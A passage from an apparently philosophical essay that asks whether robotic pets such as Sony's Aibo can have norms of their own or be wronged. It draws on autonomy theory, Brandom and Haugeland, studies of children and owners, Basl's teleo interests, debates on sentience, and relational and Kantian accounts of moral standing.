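This reply is incomplete, because many things have conditions for existing. A lake exists only if at least as much water flows in as evaporates, but a lake that dries up has not failed at anything, because it does nothing to bring in water. The protocell's own activity replaces what it loses, and when that activity ends, it makes sense to count the ending as a failure of the activity. This is enough for a standard of success and failure, but not for a reason to help the protocell.

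Self-maintenance cannot be the only source of norms for living things, either. Pacific salmon die after they spawn. A salmon that never spawned might live longer, but it would be defective by the standards of its descent and its life form. The lame dog is also a problem, because Barandiaran and Egbert define viability by the relation between a system and its surroundings, and a dog whose owner brings food to its basket may be in no danger. They could say that the lame dog can cope with fewer changes, such as its owner falling ill for a week, than a sound dog can. This explains part of what a vet means by calling the leg defective, though probably not all of it.

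### A candle flame

A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the wax vapour burns and produces more heat. A light draught makes the flame shrink and recover, while a stronger one puts it out. An equation much like the one in the worked example could describe this, including the point of no return, with x as the heat of the flame. If self-maintenance is enough for a norm, a flame seems to have one.

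In *Adaptivity* (2008), Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity requires not only a basic metabolism but also a regulatory subsystem that works partly independently of the processes it regulates. When a dog's blood sugar falls, for example, hormones make its liver release sugar. A candle has nothing that sends up more wax when its flame weakens. The weaker flame melts less wax, which weakens it further.

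This explains why a flame cannot follow a norm, but a flame may still have one. Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell has a viable region before it can swim, so its chemistry alone is supposed to establish the norm. If so, a flame's chemistry could presumably do the same. A defender could accept that a flame has a norm in a very weak sense. A better reply is that a flame is hardly an individual in Varela's sense, because it lacks a network of different parts that produce one another. But Barandiaran and Egbert admit that a single reaction like the one they model may not be enough for an individual either, so this reply may also exclude their protocell. Real cells easily qualify as individuals, but there is probably no sharp line between simpler systems that qualify and those that don't.

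Unlike a flame, Aibo has monitoring and control, so it would pass a test that required only regulation. It fails the test of self-maintenance because very little of what it regulates keeps it in existence.

### Can a cell be wrong?

In *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo reject the idea that a solitary organism can have norms. They think defenders of the idea confuse norms with dispositions, such as sugar's disposition to dissolve in water. In one of their examples, a heavy smoker called Manolo is disposed to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. His doctor warns him about his lungs, and he stops, although he still has the urge. Here a norm holds back a disposition. Nobody can correct a bacterium in this way, and it can act only on its dispositions.

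Heras-Escribano and colleagues take their main argument from the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil has learned to use the plus sign with numbers below 1,000. His teacher asks him to add 2 to 1,000, and he answers 1,004. He insists that he is going on as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000" and so on. Every example he has seen fits his version as well as the teacher's. If his own interpretation were the only standard, whatever seemed right to him would be right, and there would be no difference between following the rule and breaking it. Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that norms require a community that shares criteria of correctness and corrects its members. On their view, a cell that fails to survive has not behaved incorrectly.

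Part of the argument does not fit the protocell. The pupil's case is puzzling because his own judgement is the only standard available. The protocell makes no judgements, and its chemistry determines whether a movement helps it, so seeming right cannot become the same as being right. Heras-Escribano and colleagues also claim that nobody can distinguish a failure caused by the cell's behaviour from one caused by a hostile environment, but the two are distinguishable in Barandiaran and Egbert's model. A cell that starts too far from the food can swim straight towards it and still die, while the second cell in their simulation swam the wrong way for a time and lived.

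Heras-Escribano and colleagues could reply that this shows only success and failure. They accept that a cell's behaviour is goal-directed, but they hold that norms require training and an awareness that one might be mistaken, as well as conditions of success and failure. In this sense, no bacterium has norms, and most of a dog's bodily functions would not involve them either. A broken leg would still be a failure in a broader sense, and the question of whether Aibo can fail by a standard of its own is about failure in that broader sense. Their argument is much stronger against anyone who thinks that a bacterium follows a rule as a person does.

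Critics also say the theory is circular. It identifies individuals by their actions, distinguishes actions from mere movements by their norms, and explains the norms by the need to maintain the individual. The protocell model weakens this objection because the cell's chemistry determines the conditions it can survive in before any behaviour is added. But the modellers had to assume that the chemicals formed one cell, so the model does not explain what makes something an individual.

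### A robot built to need upkeep

Suppose a company designs a robotic pet whose soft body constantly dries and cracks. The robot has to gather water and minerals, regrow its skin and rebuild its own pumps and joints. If it falls too far behind, self-repair stops for good. The company chooses this design because people enjoy having a pet that can come to harm.

The norm seems to be the company's, because its engineers could have used tougher materials and they gave the robot needs in order to sell it. Some such needs would certainly come with a norm set by the company. If the software erased the robot's memories whenever nobody stroked it for a week, the loss would be real, but the one-week limit would be a stored number that the company could change with an update.

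The self-repairing body is different because it can fail even when everything goes as its maker wished. An artist might build the self-repairing robot to dry out in front of an audience after a month. When it does, her plan has succeeded, but the robot's repairs have failed to keep pace with the damage, and the activity that kept it going has ended. The norm by which it fails therefore does not rest wholly on her purposes. An ice sculpture also disappears as planned, but it does not fail in this way, because it was never doing anything to keep itself frozen.

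A norm can therefore belong to a machine even if someone designed the machine to have it. If a laboratory assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule to produce insulin, the bacterium would still need food to keep itself alive. Barandiaran and Egbert allow for this possibility when they write that the norms of artificial systems have "thus far" always come from designers, users or observers.

The robot's own norm would cover only what contributes to its upkeep. Fetching a ball might still serve only to amuse the owner. Begging for water would both help maintain the robot and charm its owner, and it could fail to do either. The norm would also cover less if the owner did more of the maintenance. If she patched the skin and replaced the pumps herself, the robot would again be like the machines Man and Damasio describe, which people keep running and which have no need to look after themselves.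 A dog also depends on its owner for food, but it has to digest the food and heal its cuts itself.

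## Norms that come from a community of owners

Heras-Escribano and colleagues argued that norms need a community, because somebody has to be able to correct its members. Aibo's owners form a community of sorts, in which they meet, compare their robots and plan how to look after them. Perhaps being a pet is a social role, like being money, and the people who maintain the role also determine what counts as filling it well or badly.

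A ten-pound note is worth ten pounds because people accept it at that value, not because of anything in the paper, but its holder can't make it worth twenty just by wanting to. Words work much like this. Someone who decides to use "cat" for dogs is making a mistake in English, not changing it. Both norms exist only because people keep them up, yet they apply to each person whatever she wants. If being a pet works this way, an Aibo could fail to meet a norm that its owner can't change.

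### Pethood as a role

In *Beyond Pets*, Wrye (2009) makes a sociological case that pethood is a role and that nothing inherent in an animal makes it a pet. She goes through the usual criteria and finds exceptions to each. People are not supposed to eat their pets, but some school programmes have children raise farm animals more or less as pets and then sell them for slaughter. Pets are supposed to be for pleasure rather than use, but many hunt, race or earn money through breeding. Another scholar, Eddy, defines pets as animals that people treat with unusual kindness, but by that definition a dog would stop being a pet if its owner beat it. Wrye concludes that people make something a pet by how they regard and treat it, so machines can qualify. In her view, a Tamagotchi or an Aibo is a pet, rather than just "like" one.

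Wrye's opening example is Timothy Treadwell, who for thirteen years travelled to Alaska to live among grizzly bears. He gave them names, sang and read to them, and called one his good friend. In 2003 a bear killed him. Many people complained that he had treated the bears like pets, and Wrye asks why a bear could not be one. If pethood is like money, one answer is that one man's affection cannot make a bear a pet when nobody else recognises it as one. The example also distinguishes failing as a pet from failing as a bear, since the bear that killed Treadwell was a terrible pet, if it was a pet at all, but there is no reason to think it was a defective bear.

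Wrye is less clear about whose attitudes count. She calls pets the product of human emotion invested in objects, but she also accepts that owners ignore, neglect and abuse many of them. A dog whose owner feels nothing for it is still her pet, which is why the neighbours can blame her for neglecting it. So the role of pet should depend on the wider practice of keeping pets, not on what one owner feels. Wrye also says that any creature or thing could be a pet, but then distinguishes pets from toys because pets "act back". This looks like a condition the thing itself must meet. Money has such conditions too, since people have used shells, metal and paper as money but could hardly use soap bubbles.

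### How a practice creates norms

Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), explains how a group can have norms before anyone has stated a rule. He imagines a people who let someone enter a certain hut only if he shows a leaf from the right kind of tree, and who beat anyone who enters without one. Nobody has to put the rule into words, because their actions show which entries they treat as correct and which as incorrect. Instead of beating an offender, they might bar him from the weekly festival, so that by breaking one norm he loses a permission under another.

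Owners of robotic pets could create norms in this way. If club members stopped inviting a man because he threw his Aibo about, they would be treating this as incorrect, and he could not make it correct by pointing out that the robot was his.

It is harder to see how the practice could bind the robot, which understands nothing about being a pet. People can be bound without knowing it. In Brandom's example, a man in eighteenth-century Britain who accepted the "queen's shilling" from a recruiting officer had enlisted, whether or not he understood what taking the coin meant, because other people treated him as bound. Unlike Aibo, though, the recruit could find out what he had done. He could then obey, plead or desert, and his officers could demand an explanation. An owner who smacks her Aibo only makes one movement less probable. Brandom compares such cases to a parrot trained to say "red" when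 it sees red things. The parrot responds reliably, but it doesn't know that a thing's being red rules out its being green.

On Brandom's account, then, the practice binds the owners, and Aibo is what the practice is about, as a banknote is in the case of money. People can still apply standards to such a thing. A banknote can be torn or forged, and Aibo can be a bad pet. A living pet's norms as a pet also come from people. A dog that barks all night is a bad pet, though it may be perfectly healthy, and it understands the objection to barking little better than Aibo would. But unlike Aibo, the dog is also subject to norms about how it is doing itself. The proposal would be much more interesting if a community could create norms of that kind.

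### Could every owner be wrong?

*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes Haugeland, who finds a "fatal flaw" in any account of objectivity that cannot make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something. If being mistaken means departing from what the community says, the community as a whole cannot be mistaken. That may be acceptable for greetings, but not for the health of a dog. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs. If everyone in a village fed it to their dogs and believed it did them good, they would all be wrong, even if none of them ever worked out why the dogs kept falling ill.

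Aibo's owners can all be wrong about some things, and at one time many of them seem to have been. Kamino, Šabanović and Jung, in *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, interviewed Emiko Norimatsu, who runs the Japanese repair firm A-FUN with Nobuyuki Norimatsu. She recalled that owners at first believed an Aibo would not die, because it was a machine whose parts could always be replaced. When Sony announced in 2006 that it was ending the line, they realised that a robot nobody could repair was finished. Many then threw out their broken Aibos, which was also a mistake, because A-FUN began repairing the old models in 2014. Both times, the owners were wrong about the parts and skills available for repairs. But the norm involved, that an Aibo should work as it was designed to, was borrowed from Sony.

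Judgments about how Aibo itself is doing are different. When an ERS-1000 goes in for repair, Sony's app shows the owner a picture of the robot with an ice pack on its head. Suppose owners started saying that a robot in this condition had a fever. A dog with a fever has a raised body temperature, so a thermometer reading could show that a whole clinic was wrong about it. Aibo's "fever" would consist only of people's agreement to call it one. If they all began to call it a hangover instead, no examination of the robot could show that they had been right the first time.

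Brandom has a reply to Haugeland, since he too rejects accounts that give the community the last word. In his account, each person keeps track of what the others are committed to and compares it with what she takes to be true. She can always say that everyone else is mistaken, and they can say the same of her. No verdict is final, even one that everyone shares. Two owners who disagree about whether an Aibo is content can argue in this way. But being able to argue like this doesn't guarantee that there is anything to be right about, since two chess players could have the same argument about whether a rook is sad to leave the board.

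Owners could try to set a standard for their robots that they could be right or wrong about. A club might count an Aibo as thriving only if it walks 500 steps a day, docks without help and keeps its stored value for sadness below a certain limit. All the members might believe that their robots were thriving until one of them read the logs and found that the sadness values had been high for weeks. This standard passes Haugeland's test because other findings can show that the members' impressions are wrong, even when all the members agree.

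The norm still wouldn't be Aibo's own. If the club raised the limit for sadness, the same robots would count as thriving again, and nothing about the robots would show which limit was correct. The members could be wrong about the limit that Sony's engineers had in mind, but that limit would be a norm that comes from design.

The dispute between Haugeland and Jackman helps explain how the club's norms differ from those for dogs. Haugeland holds that changing a constitutive standard changes the game, whereas Jackman thinks people may have misunderstood the game they were playing all along. If the villagers stop counting chocolate as healthy food, they will have learned something that was always true of their dogs, as Jackman's view suggests. If the club changed its standard, its members would have started a different game, as Haugeland's view suggests. A norm about how a thing itself is doing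 must therefore pass a stricter test than Haugeland's. People must be able to be wrong about what the standard is, as well as about whether the thing meets it. The club's measure of thriving fails this test, which a dog's health passes.

### What children and owners attribute to Aibo

If practice creates norms, it matters what people do with robotic pets. For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues observed 80 children in 2001 and 2002, half aged 34 to 50 months and half 58 to 74 months. In a session of about 45 minutes, each child played with an ERS-210 and a plush dog of roughly the same size while an interviewer asked questions about the dogs. The researchers varied which dog came first and counted several kinds of behaviour from video recordings.

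| Behaviour | Towards Aibo | Towards the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Affection, such as petting and hugging | 294 | 310 |
| Exploration | 221 | 150 |
| Apprehension, such as flinching | 143 | 1 |
| Attempts at reciprocity | 683 | 180 |
| Mistreatment, such as hitting and throwing | 39 | 184 |
| Moving the dog or speaking for it | 20 | 207 |

All the differences except the one for affection were statistically significant. The counts are best read as approximate, since the paper's discussion gives 668 attempts at reciprocity instead of 683, and the categories add up to slightly more than the reported totals of 1,357 for Aibo and 1,003 for the stuffed dog. An act counted as an attempt at reciprocity if the child seemed to expect an answer. One child, for example, saw Aibo searching for its ball, put the ball in front of it and said, "Kick it!"

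The children gave similar answers about Aibo and the stuffed dog. Averaged over the questions of each type, 25% of the children treated Aibo as alive and 20% the stuffed dog. For mental states the figures were 66% and 64%, and for social rapport, such as being a friend, 76% and 82%. The moral questions included whether it was all right to hit the dog or leave it alone for a week. On these, 63% of the children treated Aibo as having moral standing, and 67% the stuffed dog. The researchers put the social and moral questions to only one of two groups, so those percentages are based on about 40 of the 80 children.

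Kahn and colleagues think the children behaved as one would expect if they were treating Aibo as a live dog. The children's flinching supports this, because it suggests they thought the robot might do something to them. The low figure for mistreatment is weaker evidence, since a child might throw a plush toy but not a robot simply because the robot is hard, heavy and liable to move. The children's answers are also weak evidence, because they granted moral standing at least as readily to a stuffed toy, and few people would conclude that a stuffed toy can meet or fail a norm of its own.

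*Children's behavior toward and understanding of robotic and living dogs*, by Melson, Kahn and colleagues, describes how 72 children aged 7 to 15 interacted with an Aibo and an Australian shepherd. The children spent more time touching the shepherd and staying within arm's reach of it, and more of them credited it with mental states, sociality and moral standing. But over 60% also credited Aibo with all of these, and the children were as likely to give commands to the robot as to the dog. The Psychologist reports that they were no more likely to say it was all right to hit the robot than the dog, although older children tended to see the robot as less real.

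A child who says that you shouldn't hit a shepherd dog presumably thinks it would hurt the dog. The same answer about Aibo may mean only that you shouldn't break other people's expensive machines. In *Robotic Pets in Human Lives*, which brings together their studies of Aibo, Melson, Kahn and colleagues (2009) accept that the finding on moral standing is hard to interpret.

Any norms of pethood for Aibo would have to come from the practice of its adult owners. In *Hardware companions?*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) analysed 6,438 postings to online forums about the robot. The 182 owners who wrote them averaged about 35 postings each, so they were unusually keen. The figures were 75% for talk of Aibo as technology, 49% for lifelike essences, 60% for mental states and 59% for social rapport. The study's abstract does not specify whether these are shares of postings or of owners. Either way,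 at least 24% must have described Aibo both as technology and as in some way lifelike.

The owners seldom attributed moral standing to Aibo, for instance by saying that it deserved respect or had rights. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* reports that under 10% thought it had rights or could be blamed. Owners talked about its moods and enjoyed its company, but most apparently did not think it had moral claims on them. If norms come from a community's practice, this community had not yet created norms that gave Aibo moral standing.

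Kahn and colleagues suggest that asking whether Aibo is alive or not alive may be a faulty question, like showing people something orange and asking whether it is red or yellow. People may need a new category for machines that act on their own, adapt, and have a body and a persona. They may well already experience such a category, but not everyone applies it in the same way. Bartlett, Estivill-Castro and Seymon (2004), in *Dogs or Robots*, found that adults think Aibo has more in common with machines than with dogs, and that explaining the definition of a robot was not enough to persuade children of this. A new category would also not settle the question of norms, since we could still ask by whose standard the things in it do well or badly.

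### Scars, organ donors and birthdays

Owners today may be creating more norms than owners on the early forums did. Between May and November 2023, Waki Kamino interviewed 13 owners of robotic companions in the Tokyo area, along with people from A-FUN and two manufacturers, Sharp and Groove X, the maker of Lovot. The owners were 31 to 76 years old, and the researchers had met them during earlier fieldwork. The interviews give a detailed picture of what devoted owners expect of themselves and others, but they cannot show how common a practice is.

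A-FUN, which a former Sony engineer founded in 2011, repairs Aibos. A repair can cost up to 700 dollars and takes at least two weeks, largely because nobody makes the parts any more. The firm takes parts from other Aibos, a practice it calls organ donation (*kentai*). It began when a few owners gave up one of their own robots so that A-FUN could repair others. Many donors are now people whose parents have died and who feel guilty about throwing away a cherished robot. Before A-FUN takes the donated robots apart, a Buddhist monk chants sutras and offers incense for them at a temple. Each robot wears a tag with its family's name and the place where it lived, and the staff prop up its head so that it faces forward. A-FUN arranges these funerals for 60 to 70 Aibos a year. Refurbishing one Aibo takes five or six donated robots, so a year's funerals would supply parts for 10 to 14.

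The repairers' handling of scratches is the best evidence that owners have standards that did not come from Sony. By the original design, a new casing is better than a scratched one. But Norimatsu told Kamino that replacing scratched parts upsets owners, who see the marks as proof of a life shared with the robot. Some say the robot would no longer be the same companion without its scratches.

This custom has some features of a norm, though it could be mere preference, since what counts as damage varies between customers. An owner can be wrong about a scar, for example if she treasures a scratch that the robot actually got in the workshop. A repairer who knew the custom and polished the casing without asking would have done something wrong by the standards of the trade, even if the work was flawless. The norm applies to what repairers and owners do, and an Aibo doesn't fail or succeed at anything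 by being scratched.

Other owners have a different idea of what makes a robot the same companion. When Groove X can no longer repair a Lovot's body, it offers to move the robot's software, which it calls its soul, into a new one. A representative said the company regards a Lovot's life as eternal, which is also a commercial promise. One owner told Kamino he would be grateful for such a transfer if his Lovot burned in a fire, while an Aibo owner said she wouldn't know how to make sense of one. So some owners identify the pet with its scratched casing and others with its data. Neither group seems to have overlooked a fact about the robots, which is what Haugeland leads us to expect of things that exist by custom.

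Owners of the ERS-1000 Aibo meet weekly at the Penguin Café in Tokyo, where Tech Briefs shows them celebrating a robot's birthday. In *Constructing a Social Life with Robots*, Kamino, Jung and Šabanović (2024) followed such gatherings in homes, cafés and robot shops. They found that manufacturers and owners had worked out norms for the robots together. The companies held events, and the owners brought their robots when they met their friends.

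Because companies take part in this, the community is not wholly independent of them. Katsuno and White (2022), in *Haptic Creatures*, trace the pattern back to the Tamagotchi, which made work, duty and responsibility part of a game, and describe how companies profit from people's feelings for such creatures. If an owner feels that she ought to celebrate her Aibo's birthday, this may be partly because Sony found that owners who do so keep their subscriptions, though the interviews contain no evidence of such a calculation. A norm can still bind people when someone profits from it, as florists do from the custom of taking flowers to funerals.

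A more serious limit is that the norms hold only among people who accept them. One owner of RoBoHoN, Sharp's small humanoid robot, said that after years of living with it you no longer feel it is just an object, but that to other people robots are "just robots, like toys". She was sad to think that someone might treat them as bulky waste. If her heirs did so, they would break her friends' customs, but their own neighbours would see nothing wrong. Three Aibo owners dealt with this problem by promising to look after one another's robots when one of them died. This binds the survivors as any promise would, because each of them made it to the others.

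### An Aibo that kept looking for someone

One man Kamino interviewed had taken over his mother's Aibo. At the end of her life, the hospital allowed no human visitors but let the robot stay in her room. After she died, he and his wife kept playing with it at the hour she used to. But he looked like his mother, and the robot mistook him for her. He said that it came to him every day, searching for her, and that this was hard to watch, so they reset it and erased its memories. His wife regretted that it now has a different birthday. She said she worries about who will care for it when she dies, then laughed and said that she turns it on and off whenever it suits her.

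By the standards of the owners' practice, the couple were right to keep the robot in the family and to play with it at the usual time. Other owners might reproach them for erasing its memories, and one RoBoHoN owner, who called such memories "our accumulated history", probably would. Owners could also argue about whether the couple owed it to the mother to keep the memories. These norms are real, and the couple could break them without meaning to.

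Whether the reset was good or bad for Aibo is a different question. Suppose all the owners in Japan agreed that it was a mercy because it ended a hopeless search. They would have nothing to check that verdict against, and the same would be true if they changed their minds and called the reset a killing. By contrast, people can be wrong about a dog that keeps waiting at a station for its dead owner. They may think it is pining when it is really coming for the food that passengers give it, and they can check by watching what it does when the food stops. With Aibo, an engineer could discover that the face-recognition software had matched the son's face to the mother's record. That would explain the robot's behaviour, but it would not show whether the robot had been badly off before the reset or better off after it.

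A defender of the social view can reply that this asks too much. English grammar rests only on what people do, but a speaker's mistakes are still her own. Likewise, a judge's duties exist only because a society maintains its courts, but a judge who takes bribes has herself failed. Such norms cause trouble for the argument that Aibo has no norms of its own, which says that all of Aibo's norms rest on the *purposes* of its makers and owners. Customs can arise without anyone intending them, and the respect for scars may have arisen this way. If it did, the argument's second premise is false as stated.

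The argument still holds when extended to customs. A norm is a thing's own only if it does not rest wholly on the purposes or customs of others. The judge and the speaker meet this condition because they take part in the practices that bind them. The judge can appeal to the law against her colleagues, and the speaker's usage helps sustain English. Aibo cannot object to a norm, hold an owner to one or recognise that it has broken one. It does affect its owners' practice, as it did when it mistook a son for his mother, but the weather affects farmers' customs in much the same way without taking part in them.

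A dog can't do much of this either, which is why the norms of being a good pet are not the dog's own. This comparison need not privilege the natural over the mechanical, which Wrye warns against and would probably suspect here. The owners of the self-repairing robot imagined earlier could also be wrong about how it was doing, since it could be drying out while they all agreed that it was thriving. Living in a household may even give a dog new ways of doing badly, if it comes to depend on company and then has to spend its days alone. The household's customs create that dependence, but the people in it can't decide whether the dog minds being alone.

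## Whether a robotic pet can be wronged

An owner who leaves her dog alone all day may be wronging the dog. If she leaves her Aibo in a cupboard for a year, it is less clear whom, if anyone, she has wronged. Aibo's norms all seem to be borrowed, but the self-repairing robot imagined earlier would have at least one norm of its own, because it could dry out regardless of what anyone wanted. Even so, an owner who let it dry out would not necessarily wrong it. To show that she would, we would have to show that the robot can fail to meet a norm, that it has a good of its own, and that its good gives other people reasons to act. Each of the first two claims could be true while the next is false.

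### From failing to being wronged

A thermostat that lets the room fall to 10 degrees when someone has set it to 20 fails to meet a norm. The people in the room are worse off, but there is no obvious sense in which the thermostat is. Its norm comes from its users, but even when a norm is a thing's own, meeting it may not be good for that thing. For example, selection could make taking themselves apart one of the self-copying robots' functions, and it is hard to believe that this would be good for them.

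Having a good of its own may not be enough for something to be wronged either. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, point out that it seems good for a plant to get sunlight and water and bad for it to be eaten, even if plants have no consciousness. Some philosophers conclude that plants matter morally for their own sake. But a gardener can accept that drought is bad for a dandelion and still see no reason to water it.

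It can be wrong to damage a thing, such as a painting in a museum, without wronging the thing itself. In *Relational nonhuman personhood*, Delon (2023) explains that we wrong a particular being when we fail in a duty we owe to it. He also quotes four conditions for moral status from the philosopher Simon May. The being must have interests that someone can further. People must have a moral reason to further those interests as such, not just to do things that happen to serve them. Furthering the interests must not be just a means to something else, and the reason must come from the value of the being itself.

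Suppose an owner charges her Aibo every night so that it can entertain her guests. Even if Aibo had an interest in being charged, she would be serving that interest for her guests' sake, so her conduct would not show whether she owed it to the robot to charge it. We would also first need to know whether a robot has interests at all.

### Basl on the interests of machines

The philosopher John Basl argued in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* (2014) that it may be easier for a machine to have interests than most people think. He distinguishes psychological interests, such as a dog's interest in avoiding pain, from what he calls teleo interests, which require no mind. A thing has a teleo interest in whatever helps it perform its functions. If drought is bad for a dandelion, which has no wishes, this is presumably because its roots and leaves cannot perform their functions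 without water. On the selected-effects account, these functions come from natural selection.

Designers and manufacturers also select things for what they do, so the argument extends to Aibo roughly as follows:

1. If a dandelion has interests, then having functions that come from selection is enough to give a thing interests.
2. Aibo has functions that come from selection.
3. So if a dandelion has interests, Aibo has interests too.

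The argument leaves open whether we should accept that Aibo has interests or deny that dandelions do. Basl's later book *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019) uses the comparison against people who believe that every living thing matters morally for its own sake. He thinks that if they cannot exclude thermostats from the moral community, they have good reason to give up their view.

Even if Aibo's functions only reflect what people want, this does not show that it lacks interests. People also shaped maize, whose cobs hold their grain so firmly that the plant can hardly spread its own seed, yet drought is no less bad for maize than for its wild relatives. The first premise is more open to objection. Maize builds and repairs itself, and drought threatens that activity. If this is why drought is bad for the plant, then the self-repairing robot has interests, but a thermostat and an Aibo do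 not.

Basl himself thinks people need not care about the teleo interests of current machines. We have no good reason to think those machines have minds, so teleo interests are the only ones they could have. These interests usually match what owners want. The owner of a thermostat, for example, wants it to control the heating. When the two conflict, as when someone scraps a machine that still works, the interests of beings with minds take priority.

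This priority has to be very strict. Suppose a thermostat's interest in working counted one ten-millionth as much as a dog's interest in avoiding an injury. If such weights add up, we should let the dog be injured to keep eleven million thermostats working, which is absurd. Basl could reply that no number of teleo interests outweighs a psychological one. But then teleo interests would affect what we ought to do only when no being with a mind had anything at stake, and it is hard to think of a machine whose owner has no preference about it.

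Aibo's teleo interests would also be strangely easy to satisfy. If Sony issued an update that gave the robot the function of lying still, lying still would become good for it. Plants are different, since nobody can help a dandelion that needs water by changing the function of its roots.

### Whether only feeling counts

Many philosophers would say that a thermostat and a dandelion have no claims on us because neither feels anything. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) reviews 294 papers, books and other discussions of whether artificial beings deserve moral consideration. Scholars proposed many criteria, including autonomy, rationality and dignity, but seemed to invoke sentience or consciousness most often.

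If nothing is ever pleasant or unpleasant for a being, it cannot mind what we do to it. A simple form of utilitarianism also uses sentience to compare beings. In Witkowski and Schwitzgebel's example, if a dog can feel about half as much pleasure and suffering as a human, its interests have about half the weight. On this view, the interests of an Aibo that feels nothing have no weight, however high its stored value for sadness rises.

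The main objection is that sentience may be too narrow a requirement for being a moral patient. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel describe a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers about a being he calls Spock, who has conscious perceptions and thoughts and makes rational decisions but never feels pleasure or pain. It would seem wrong to kill Spock just because he was in the way. If so, a being can be a moral patient without being sentient. The example gives little support to the idea that Aibo can be wronged, though, because killing Spock seems wrong due to his conscious life and his plans for it.

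The British philosopher Steve Torrance described a stricter position, which he called the organic view, in *Ethics and Consciousness in Artificial Agents* (2008). It holds that sentience depends on the kinds of self-organisation and self-regulation that living organisms have, so a computer-controlled robot is unlikely to be sentient or to deserve moral concern for its own sake, however well it behaves. Torrance argued that people who design ethical machines should take this view seriously, though he did not insist that it was correct.

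Whether the organic view excludes all robotic pets depends on what "organic" means. If it refers to what a body is made of, a defender of the view has to explain why carbon should matter, and Witkowski and Schwitzgebel doubt that similarity of body should decide the question. If it refers to self-maintenance, the self-repairing robot might qualify. But bacteria also maintain themselves, and most people doubt that bacteria feel anything. The defender then has to say what else sentience requires and whether a machine could have it.

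### A robot that regrets being switched off

The roboticist Alan Winfield used to think that a robot could behave as if it had feelings but could not really have them. He explains why he became less sure in *Your robot doggie could really be pleased to see you* (Robohub, 2014). An aircraft imitates the flight of birds, but it also really flies. Winfield argues that a robot could likewise both imitate intelligence and really be intelligent, and he came to believe that the same might be true of feelings.

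Winfield thinks a robot would need more than a programmed tail wag. He proposes giving it a self-model, a simulation of itself that it uses to predict how various actions would affect it. Such a robot might show something like regret about being switched off. If it also modelled the effects of actions on other robots and on people, it might show guilt, pleasure or even love. Winfield thinks its decisions could express these feelings so authentically that nobody could plausibly deny it had them.

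In a postscript, Winfield reports a colleague's objection that this would produce artificial empathy but not artificial emotion. He replies that he does not understand emotions well enough to argue, and that he really has artificial subjectivity in mind. The colleague has a point, because a robot's prediction and scoring of an outcome could fully explain how it behaves. For example, a robot might predict that its owner will switch it off at eight o'clock, score this outcome at minus five and hide under the sofa at ten to eight. Few people think a chess program fears losing its queen, although it also calculates how each move would affect its own position.

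The comparison with flight does not settle whether a robot feels anything. Anything that stays in the air by means of its wings is flying, and an observer can see it doing so. But an observer could see everything a robot does and still not know whether it feels.

We rely on behaviour to judge whether a dog is in pain, but no engineer designed the dog's whine to convince us. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has called a similar difficulty with AI the gaming problem, because a system can reproduce the signs we use to detect sentience without having whatever normally causes them. Robotic pets are an especially clear case, since Sony's engineers designed Aibo's variables to look like a temperament. A self-model that engineers built for some other purpose, such as avoiding falls, would be somewhat better evidence of sentience. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) finds no case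 for thinking that the robotic pets sold so far are conscious or sentient.

### Standing that comes from relationships

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and the media scholar David Gunkel want to approach moral standing differently, partly because feelings are hard to detect. The usual method is to find out what properties a being has and then decide how to treat it. They object that we cannot look into anyone's mind, that philosophers disagree about what consciousness is, and that people in the past confidently denied standing to animals and to other human beings. In practice, they argue, people relate to others first. People name a dog, talk to it and feel that it calls for a response, and in their view its moral standing develops through that relationship. Gunkel therefore bases moral consideration on how a being "is treated in actual social situations and circumstances", as quoted by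 Harris and Anthis.

Some robotic pets already have a social position of this kind. Harris and Anthis note that Paro, the robotic seal, received a household registry in the Japanese city of Nanto in 2010. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel distinguish whether a being matters for its own sake from whether it matters because of its internal properties. If Paro's standing came from its place in a society, it would not depend on Paro's internal properties, but people could still owe Paro consideration for its own sake.

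The main objection to a relational view is that relationships can be missing or mistaken. Nobody relates to a stray dog that lives and dies on a rubbish tip, but someone who tortures it still wrongs it. The view also seems wrong about a society that treats a group of people as things, since their moral standing should not depend on their oppressors changing. For robotic pets, standing would vary from one house to the next, so a robot could lose it when somebody inherited the robot.

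Coeckelbergh denies that this makes every way of treating others acceptable. He thinks that communities learn from moral experience and that people should always be free to question how their own community treats others. This is a reasonable account of how attitudes to animals have changed. But when people learned to treat dogs better, they learned, among other things, that dogs suffer, and they could have learned this about a dog nobody was attached to. It is unclear what the owners of robotic pets could learn in the same way if the robots' standing consisted in how people treated them.

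Relationships could still matter in a more limited way. Delon, who has his own cat in mind, gives a relational account of what we owe to animals, but he also assumes that these animals meet May's conditions and so have interests. On such a view, living with a cat may create or shape duties towards her because things can already go badly for her. Living with Aibo could not create or shape duties towards it unless it had interests too.

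### Kant's dog

The case for treating robots well may not depend on whether they can be wronged. In his lectures on ethics, Kant discusses a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer work. Kant thinks the man breaks no duty to the dog, because it is incapable of judgement, but that he damages his own capacity for kindness, which he ought to exercise towards other people. The man's duty concerning the dog is therefore indirect, and he owes it to himself and to humanity.

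Coeckelbergh takes the "Kantian dog" as his model for social robots. He sets aside whether a robot has any standing of its own and argues that we should give it indirect standing if any one of four conditions holds:

- Other people would regard someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person, or as likely to mistreat human beings.
- Someone has become attached to the robot.
- Someone is playing or working with it, and the activity is worth continuing.
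- Someone seriously doubts whether it has moral standing.

Kicking the Aibo that the man in Tokyo inherited from his mother would be wrong under the second condition, because of what the robot means to him. Kicking a robot footballer off the pitch during a match would be wrong under the third. Both verdicts are plausible, but the same reasoning could cover a photograph of his mother or the football. Coeckelbergh accepts that his arguments also cover teddy bears, but says they apply more strongly to a robot because people become attached to it more readily.

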